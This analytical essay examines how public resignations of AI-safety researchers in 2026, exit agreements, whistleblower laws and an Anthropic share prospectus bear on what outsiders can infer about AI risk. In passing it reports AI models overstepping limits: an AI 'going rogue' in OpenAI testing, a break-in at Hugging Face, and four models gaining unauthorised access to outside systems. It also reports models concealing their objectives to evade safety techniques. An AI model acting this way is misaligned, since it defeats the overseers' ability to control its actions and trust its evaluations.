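Hubinger's post confirming the risk could even be mildly reassuring about the company. Suppose the head of alignment research would publicly agree with a critic 30% of the time at a company that tolerates dissent, and 10% of the time at one that punishes it. The post would then be three times as likely at a tolerant company, whatever it implied about the technology. The risk of punishment would also explain why current staff didn't go further. They could fairly safely agree that AI is dangerous, because the company's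 own share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Calling their employer reckless two months before it went public would have been riskier, so the fact that they didn't is only weak evidence that they disagreed with Coxon.

Benton had already resigned in late August to join the evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he said Coxon's post had made him want to say more about why he left. He wrote that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety, which is closer to Coxon's charge than anything Hubinger wrote. He also thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face partly through luck. Outsiders who had heard only about his new job would not have known most of this.

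Much of the evidence behind these confirmations probably came from the same experiments and conversations, because Hubinger had managed Benton and both worked on safety at the same company as Marks. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was further removed from this group, but his statement that the moment called for "extreme caution" is much vaguer than a claim of a 10% chance of extinction.

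The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the response a preference cascade, in which one person's honesty makes it safer for others to say what they already thought. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) lists nine experts who warned of catastrophe and reports that staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI spoke up after Coxon. The timing fits Mowshowitz's description, but some of these people had already been fairly open about their views. Benton pointed out that the heads of all three companies had already signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and many readers had not known how many insiders believed this, though the insiders themselves had.

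In a CNN interview on 13 September, Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. In his essay on slowing AI development, published a day earlier, he wrote that pacing the frontier "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In paddo's view, Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing, and his agreement changed nothing. The first point is fair, but the second is too strong, because a month later Anthropic gave METR's staff access much like that of its own employees. That step may have had nothing to do with Coxon, though, and it didn't commit Anthropic to a slower pace.

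Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues more cynically that warnings of extinction can also advertise how powerful the technology is. This is a reasonable worry about a company preparing to sell shares, and about employees who own them. It is less convincing about a researcher who gave up his shares, and an admission that the company has no plan for controlling its product is unlikely to attract customers.

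### David Robinson

Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained why he had left in an essay in The Atlantic (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that this no longer works now that mistakes could be so serious. As evidence, he cited the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and several layers of protection so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

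OpenAI had itself disclosed the incidents he cited, so nobody needed to take his word for them. He added his own judgement about their cause, blaming the company's rush from one launch to the next. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices". Someone with a personal grudge would probably have been less generous.

A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. The company also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That week it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed its safety tests. The cancellation shows that the tests could stop a launch, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of Robinson's essay. It also fits his complaint,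 since the company had found the problem late, by trying the model out.

The safeguards OpenAI described after its September pause were roughly the kind Robinson had recommended. OpenAI was already working on the problem when he resigned, so outsiders can't tell how much he influenced the company.

### How many people leave

The public resignations are a small and unrepresentative sample of departures. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI that spring, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people had been working there on the safety of artificial general intelligence and only about 16 remained. He thought those who left had given up individually.

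The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 67% of OpenAI's employees were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 80% at Anthropic. If people leave at a steady rate, about 18% of OpenAI's employees leave each year. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose five or six people in a year, but OpenAI's safety researchers had lost about 14 in less than a year.

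The gap looks too large to be luck, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Kokotajlo, who made the count, was a critic of the company. OpenAI had also dissolved the Superalignment team, and people often leave after a reorganisation whatever they think of the risks.

Nolan reports that Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees. If 80% of staff stay for two years, about 11% leave each year, which would be more than 500 people at a company of that size. Sharma, Benton and Coxon were three of those who left in 2026. Most of the others presumably had ordinary reasons, but SignalFire's figures don't separate people who left over safety from people who left for other reasons.

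### How contracts buy silence

Under OpenAI's old exit agreements, former employees could lose their vested (already earned) shares for criticising the company. The agreements were hard to refuse, because for many employees those shares were most of what they owned, and Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that people who did not sign could lose them too. She also reported that the agreement forbade signers to mention that it existed.

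Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, saying he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although he expected that refusing would lose him shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later let him keep the shares, but outsiders should judge the strength of his signal by the loss he expected when he refused.

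After Piper's report, Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Piper then published company documents, some with his signature, that allowed OpenAI to take shares back. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and released them from the promise not to criticise it unless the promise was mutual. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that other OpenAI agreements had discouraged staff from contacting regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to contact them.

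Anthropic had used similar promises in some severance agreements. In July of that year, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had stopped doing so and would not enforce the old promises against people who raised safety concerns.

Such terms make quiet departures much harder to interpret. Suppose that 60% of worried employees who leave would criticise the company if they were free to, but only 6% would if they might lose their shares, and that contented employees never criticise it. Without the terms, contented employees who leave are 2.5 times as likely as worried ones to do so quietly. With the terms, they are only 1.06 times as likely, so outsiders can learn almost nothing from a quiet departure. The friendly or silent exits from OpenAI before May 2024 are therefore poor evidence that those people had no complaints.

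The change also affects how outsiders should interpret Coxon's criticism. Under the old terms, a former OpenAI employee who wrote that the company was gambling with people's lives might have lost everything he had earned there. If Coxon's agreement did not include those terms, he risked less than Kokotajlo did. Companies can still discourage criticism in other ways, such as limiting who may sell shares in a private offering. OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 may also have discouraged it.

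### What whistleblower laws protect

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish certain employees for reporting a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Developers also may not use contracts to prevent these reports. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

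Few of the people in this section would clearly have benefited from the Act. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which might include Robinson but probably not Coxon, who trained models. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not posts on X or essays in The Atlantic. An employee who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast may also have no specific danger to report. California's older whistleblower law covers employees generally, but it protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and it is legal to race to build superintelligence.

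The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Under the Act's timetable, this protection began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office had opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. The directive protects contractors as well as current and former employees, and they cannot sign away their rights under it. It also protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent. But it only covers people who report breaches of the rules, and an American researcher working in San Francisco would have difficulty relying on it.

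The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former workers who tell regulators, Congress or their managers about violations of federal law or failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger. Employers could not make workers waive these rights, and workers fired illegally could get their jobs back with double back pay. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, which will lapse if it is still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

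Better legal protection won't necessarily produce more public warnings. An employee who can safely report to the attorney general may do so and keep their job, so outsiders could see fewer resignations even if officials receive more information. California partly addresses this by requiring its attorney general to publish an annual anonymized summary of these reports from 2027. A count of reports would be a better guide than a count of resignations, especially if it also showed how many reports officials had found justified.

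### Whether to stay or leave

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, published an open letter to researchers at the leading companies, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026). He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to release. He said that neither the United States, nor China, nor any company was prepared to build such systems safely, and he doubted that governments would regulate in time.

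Bengio said he had once ignored warnings himself because he needed to believe in his work to keep doing it. People who stay at a company now may be reasoning the same way. He quoted Coxon's remark to Time that colleagues had stayed out of something like fatalism. They thought the race would happen anyway and that the best they could do was make their part of it as safe as possible. If that is right, the decision of many safety researchers to stay is poor evidence that they find the risk acceptable.

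He had an interest in the outcome too. He had founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and according to the letter, it and similar groups lack time "and people like you". The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. This doesn't make his argument wrong, and he may well have founded LawZero because he already believed it, but a researcher weighing his advice should know that he was also recruiting.

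One reason to stay, which Bengio conceded, is that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Benton wrote that many safety researchers also expect less conscientious people would replace them. That argument is strongest for someone whose work a replacement would do badly or not at all, and weaker for someone who mainly helps get a model ready for release sooner or whose name reassures customers that the company is careful.

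Coxon's case is another argument for staying. Hubinger and Marks had more influence because they still worked at Anthropic. If both had resigned the month before, their statements would have come from two more former employees, and the company could have said that they no longer knew what was happening there. But they might have said nothing that week if Coxon had not left first.

Benton chose a middle course by moving to METR. He would no longer take part in Anthropic's research, but he might still see evidence that the public can't, and he could publish conclusions without asking a manager. This option lasts only while companies give evaluators access, and an evaluator can't do the everyday work of making a model safer.

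### How advice about leaving changes what exits reveal

If many safety researchers took Bengio's advice, outsiders would have to interpret resignations differently. The table uses invented figures for the chance that one researcher leaves in a given year under three norms.

| Norm among safety researchers | Chance of leaving if there is no serious new problem | Chance of leaving if there is one | Ratio of leaving, for "serious problem" | Ratio of staying, for "no serious problem" |
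|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and argue | 1% | 5% | 5 | 1.04 |
| Leave on principle | 20% | 24% | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| Leave if the company breaks a stated safety commitment | 1% | 60% | 60 | 2.5 |

Outsiders learn almost nothing when a safety researcher stays at an AI company, and what they learn from a resignation depends on how common resignations are. If researchers normally stay and argue, a resignation is rare and fairly strong evidence that something has gone wrong. But if many leave on principle, most departures show only that the person accepted an argument anyone could read, and outsiders would be wrong to take a wave of them as a sign of hidden danger.

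A researcher who says in advance what would make them resign gives outsiders much better evidence. The condition must be something that outsiders or an evaluator can recognise, such as the company releasing a model before finishing a particular test, and the researcher must be able to afford to resign. If outsiders believe the promise, they can learn from the researcher's staying as well as from their leaving. Of the resignations described here, only Leike's came close to this pattern, because OpenAI had publicly promised his team a fifth of its computing power, but he had not announced beforehand that he would leave if the company broke its promise.

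Bengio's letter could also make some later resignations more informative. A safety researcher who considered it in October 2026 and stayed has already rejected the general case for leaving. If that person resigns a year later, something has probably changed, and outsiders should ask what. But the researchers most troubled by the risks may have gone by then, leaving fewer people inside who would recognise a serious problem and be willing to resign over it.

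## How investors and the public respond

When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to go public. Prospective investors had to consider how his departure would affect the company's value. Other people had more reason to ask whether they could trust the company with a dangerous technology.

Shareholders can benefit from a release that is bad for everyone else, because they can't lose more than the company is worth. Suppose releasing a model would earn a $200 billion company $10 billion but carry a 1% chance of an accident that does $2 trillion of damage. The shareholders' expected loss is $2 billion, so they want the release. The expected damage to society is $20 billion, twice the profit. If a safety team stops this release, the share price should fall even though the team was right. These figures are invented, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors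 include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors an AI catastrophe might cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover.

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complained that the company had written very little about the risks to everyone else, and proposed a second prospectus addressed to the public.

### Microsoft's share price in November 2023

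OpenAI had no public share price when its board dismissed Sam Altman, so people watched Microsoft's. The announcement came about half an hour before trading ended on Friday 17 November. Microsoft's shares fell 1.7% that day, though part of the fall may have come before the announcement. Robison (2023) reported before 4 a.m. Eastern time on Monday that Microsoft was hiring Altman and Greg Brockman, so traders knew before the market opened. The shares then rose 2.1% to a record close of $377.44, according to CNN's *Microsoft stock hits all-time high after hiring former OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023). They were still near that record on Wednesday, after Altman had returned to OpenAI, according to TradingView's *MSFT*.

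Fortune (2023) calculated at midday on Monday that Microsoft had gained $63 billion in market value since Friday. Much of that gain probably had nothing to do with Altman. NBC Philadelphia reported that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 0.74% the same day. At the close, Microsoft's rise exceeded the index's by about 1.4 percentage points, or $37 billion. Large companies' shares often move that much for no obvious reason. Over Friday and Monday together, Microsoft rose only about 0.4%, less than the index gained on Monday alone.

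CNN (2023) reported that the Wedbush analyst Dan Ives thought hiring the two men had put Microsoft in an even stronger position in AI. Microsoft's share price is consistent with that view, but it was about the same on Wednesday, when the two were no longer going to work there. Investors may have cared only that Microsoft kept its access to OpenAI's people and technology, wherever they worked. Or they may have thought the affair too small to matter much to a company worth $2.8 trillion.

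None of this is evidence about whether the directors were right. Microsoft's shareholders would have gained from hiring OpenAI's staff whether or not Altman had been candid with the board. OpenAI's shareholders faced very different prospects that Monday, when the planned sale of employees' shares was close to collapse.

OpenAI's investors had also promised to put the mission first. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, reports that they had signed an undertaking that the company's charter "always comes first", even if they lost their whole stake. They did not have to give anything up for this promise until a board acted on the mission as it saw it. Vinod Khosla, the first venture capitalist to back OpenAI, then asked publicly whether the board meeting had been legal.

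### When executives leave

Financial economists have mostly found no typical market reaction to a change in top management. In *Stock Prices and Top Management Changes* (1988), Jerold Warner, Ross Watts and Karen Wruck detected no average movement in share prices when companies announced such changes. Gains when bad managers leave can cancel out losses when good ones do.

The uncertainty is easier to measure. *The Impact of CEO Turnover on Equity Volatility* (2005), by Matthew Clayton, Jay Hartzell and Joshua Rosenberg, examined 872 changes of chief executive between 1979 and 1995. Share prices swung more widely after a change, even when the old chief executive had left voluntarily and an insider had taken over, and they swung even more after a dismissal.

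Silence about the reason seems to make the reaction worse, as Dewally and Peck found for directors. But the average fall that Fahlenbrach and colleagues found around surprise departures is too small to detect in a single case. If a company's shares typically move 2% a day, a fall of 0.5% can't be distinguished from ordinary movement. Averaging over the study's 361 departures reduces that noise to about 0.1%. A headline that links one resignation to one day's share price is therefore nearly worthless as evidence, unless the movement is very large.

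### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus, part of its S-1 registration statement, on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares the length of the prospectus's risk section with those of other technology companies. Anthropic's ran to 69,800 words, Quantinuum's to 50,400 and Meta's to 15,600.

Anthropic warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence and acknowledged that people held this concern even "within our organization". An investor who had read about Coxon learned little new from the general warning, but did learn that the company would not dismiss such fears as the view of a few outsiders. According to Nolan, Anthropic also listed the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a risk.

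Anthropic also treated speaking out about safety as a business risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company expected its policy positions and its executives' statements to keep attracting criticism from powerful politicians. It listed possible consequences, including investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and unfavourable visa decisions for its staff, but expected to continue its advocacy. Semafor's satirical prospectus, *How do you price the end of the world?*, also lists employees who post freely on social media as a risk to the company.

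Investors also wanted to know how much profit Anthropic would give up for safety. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised them to check whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earned from its best models. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that some investors might value the shares less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose.

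According to Mills, Anthropic admitted that its success depends largely on having the best models and that this could conflict with safety. It also said that capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company had still understated the conflict. He concluded that it was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

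The economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that a speaker can sometimes be more credible in public than in private, because a lie that pleases one audience would alienate the other. A company has a reason to tell the public that it will sacrifice profit for safety and to tell investors that it won't. A promise made in a blog post is more believable if the company repeats it in a prospectus, because investors read the prospectus. By the same reasoning, Mowshowitz's complaint should worry anyone who had relied on the blog posts.

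The State of AI, an online publication, argued that talking about extinction had done Anthropic little harm for five years and had even helped its brand, whereas a prospectus exposes it to legal liability. It is right about the liability, but that liability comes mostly from leaving risks out. Buyers can sue over an important omission, while a company that lists too many risks is seldom in trouble, so lawyers tend to include everything. A reassuring sentence in a prospectus is therefore better evidence than an alarming one.

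But not all such warnings are boilerplate. John Campbell and colleagues found in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014) that companies facing more risk disclosed more of it, and that investors took the disclosures into account. Specific admissions are also harder to explain as legal caution, because a seller would normally prefer to leave them out. Anthropic, for example, wrote that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. It added that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they are aligned might decline.

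Investors still paid a high price for the shares. Nolan reports that on 19 November, the first day of trading, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. They demanded a ban on using AI systems to autonomously build more powerful ones, and Coxon spoke to the crowd.

Investors could have believed the warnings and still paid the high price. A belief that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade gives an investor no financial reason to prefer a supermarket's shares to Anthropic's, because all investments would be worthless if that happened. A smaller disaster that ruined Anthropic but not its competitors would matter much more to the price. Financial markets are therefore a poor guide to the risk that worried Coxon most.

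### A lawsuit over support for slowing down

The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Such an agreement would hurt customers if it meant they paid the same price for products that improved more slowly.

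Several hundred matching signatures in support of a slowdown are hard to interpret. Executives may have signed because they have all seen alarming evidence, because each is copying the others, or because they have made a deal. Telephone and internet subscribers faced the same difficulty in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), when they accused regional phone companies of agreeing not to compete with one another. American courts require more than similar behaviour to infer an agreement. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company could have had its own reasons to stay out of the others' territory, and the subscribers had not given enough facts to suggest an agreement.

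AI executives have a harder time than the phone companies in one respect, because several have said openly that they would slow down if their rivals did. A lawyer could call that an invitation to collude, though someone who sincerely feared a race would say the same thing. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

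The threat of being sued makes it riskier for executives to support a slowdown publicly, so those who still do are more likely to mean it. The same threat gives cautious lawyers a reason to stop executives from saying anything. Outsiders could then mistake silence on legal advice for a loss of concern.

### Why apparent approval is persuasive

Most people will never read a prospectus or an evaluator's report, and they judge a company partly by how others seem to regard it. Management researchers use "legitimacy" to mean people's judgement that something is acceptable, whether or not that judgement is right. They distinguish a person's own opinion ("propriety") from the belief that people in general accept the thing ("validity").

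Leigh Tost's *An Integrative Model of Legitimacy Judgments* (2011) describes two ways people judge whether an organisation is legitimate. Sometimes they assess for themselves whether it serves their interests, treats people with respect and behaves morally. More often they save effort by assuming that an organisation others accept must be acceptable. They keep this judgement until something unexpected makes them reconsider it. A researcher resigning with a warning about extinction could have that effect on someone who had assumed that AI companies were ordinary technology firms.

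In *The "Macro" and the "Micro" of Legitimacy* (2015), Alex Bitektine and Patrick Haack argue that people may privately disapprove of an organisation but say nothing. When the media, government and courts all appear to accept it, critics keep quiet because they expect disapproval or worse if they speak. Their silence makes acceptance look more widespread than it is. If the apparent agreement breaks down, opinion can seem to change suddenly, as in Kuran's account of the revolutions of 1989.

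Both papers are theoretical, but laboratory experiments support part of the argument. In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy (2009) had people taste a bad wine that others had already praised. Those who gave in and praised it too then publicly criticised the one person who had disagreed, apparently to make their own praise look sincere. Colleagues who attack someone for resigning may likewise be defending their own decision to stay.

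The theory predicts different responses to events at OpenAI in 2023 and at AI companies in 2026. In November 2023, 97% of the staff appeared to support Altman, and many outsiders probably took that as a sign his return was legitimate. After Coxon's resignation, the public could see that some insiders disapproved too, which made it safer for anyone to express doubts.

### What warnings change in experiments

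*Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. Participants were still much more worried about present harms.

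So warnings can change opinion, at least for a few minutes after people read a headline. The experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts or what happens when people also hear the other side, as anyone following Coxon's story would have.

Coxon's most credible claim was about what his colleagues believed. Climate researchers have tested what happens when people learn that experts agree. In *A 27-Country Test of Communicating the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2024), Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues told some of their 10,527 participants that almost all climate scientists think humans are causing climate change. This raised their estimates of how many scientists agree by 0.47 standard deviations, but moved their own beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations. It did not directly increase their support for public action.

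Many participants had probably made up their minds about climate change years earlier, so a message about AI might have a larger effect. But AI researchers disagree far more than climate scientists do, which should make their opinions less persuasive. Coxon's posts could easily have convinced a reader that people at AI companies are frightened without making the reader much more frightened.

People also consider whether a warning serves the messenger's interests. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an argument about the powers of courts and prosecutors. A convicted criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for weaker powers but highly persuasive when he argued, against his own interests, for stronger ones. An AI researcher who gives up shares to warn about AI should benefit from the same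 effect, unless readers find another motive. Some have, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, which mentions claims that the warnings were "marketing hype" before AI companies went public.

### Attention and opinion after September 2026

Coxon's resignation attracted attention, but the number of readers doesn't measure its effect on opinion. People can read a post, share it and argue about it without changing their minds.

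Polls from the following weeks show a worried public. A Quinnipiac poll in September 2026 found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), published on 8 October, found that 64% held this view, while only 8% said development was too slow. Neither poll shows whether opinion changed after 8 September, because that would require asking the same question shortly before and soon after that date.

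Comparing different polls can make public opinion appear to have changed when it hasn't. In June 2025 YouGov found that 43% of Americans were concerned about AI causing the end of the human race. Quinnipiac's 73% is much higher, but the polls were conducted 15 months apart by different pollsters who asked different questions. More people will say that AI "could threaten" survival than that they worry about it ending the human race.

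The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. Its results give some idea of how opinion responded to earlier events.

| When Pew asked | More concerned than excited | What had happened since the previous poll |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | |
| December 2022 | 38% | OpenAI released ChatGPT, two weeks earlier |
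| August 2023 | 52% | ChatGPT spread widely, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI |
| August 2024 | 51% | OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and Jan Leike resigned |
| June 2025 | 50% | |

In Pew's polling, concern about AI in daily life rose by 14 percentage points in the period when Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google. In those months, tens of millions of people also used a chatbot for the first time, and open letters called for a pause in AI development, so we can't tell from the poll how much of the rise, if any, was due to his departure. Concern didn't rise in the year of OpenAI's boardroom crisis and the resignations that followed, although both were widely reported. People may have seen them as a company's internal quarrel. But because Pew asked about daily life, its polls could miss a change in how many people fear extinction.

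Isolating the effect of Coxon's resignation would be just as hard. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, stopped training again on 20 September and dismissed three safety researchers just before the AP-NORC poll came out. Politicians were also campaigning for the November elections. In August, before Coxon resigned, Gizmodo noted that politicians of both parties were increasingly campaigning against AI, and relayed a report that Anthropic would list the public backlash as a key risk in its prospectus.

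A real effect could also be too small for an ordinary poll to detect. Suppose 40% of adults heard about the resignation and 5% of those changed their minds about the risk. National opinion would move by two points, but two polls of 1,000 people each can easily differ by four points by chance. A pollster would need nearly 10,000 people in each poll to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

Researchers sometimes get better evidence when a survey happens to be under way as news breaks. They can then compare people who answered in the days before the news with those who answered in the days after, much as Knight and Chiang did with newspaper endorsements. Because the two groups answer only a few days apart, other events have less time to affect the results. A useful survey would include separate questions about whether people had heard of the resignation, what they thought AI researchers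 believed, how likely they themselves thought a catastrophe was, and whether they trusted the company. The climate experiment suggests that answers about what researchers believe would change the most.
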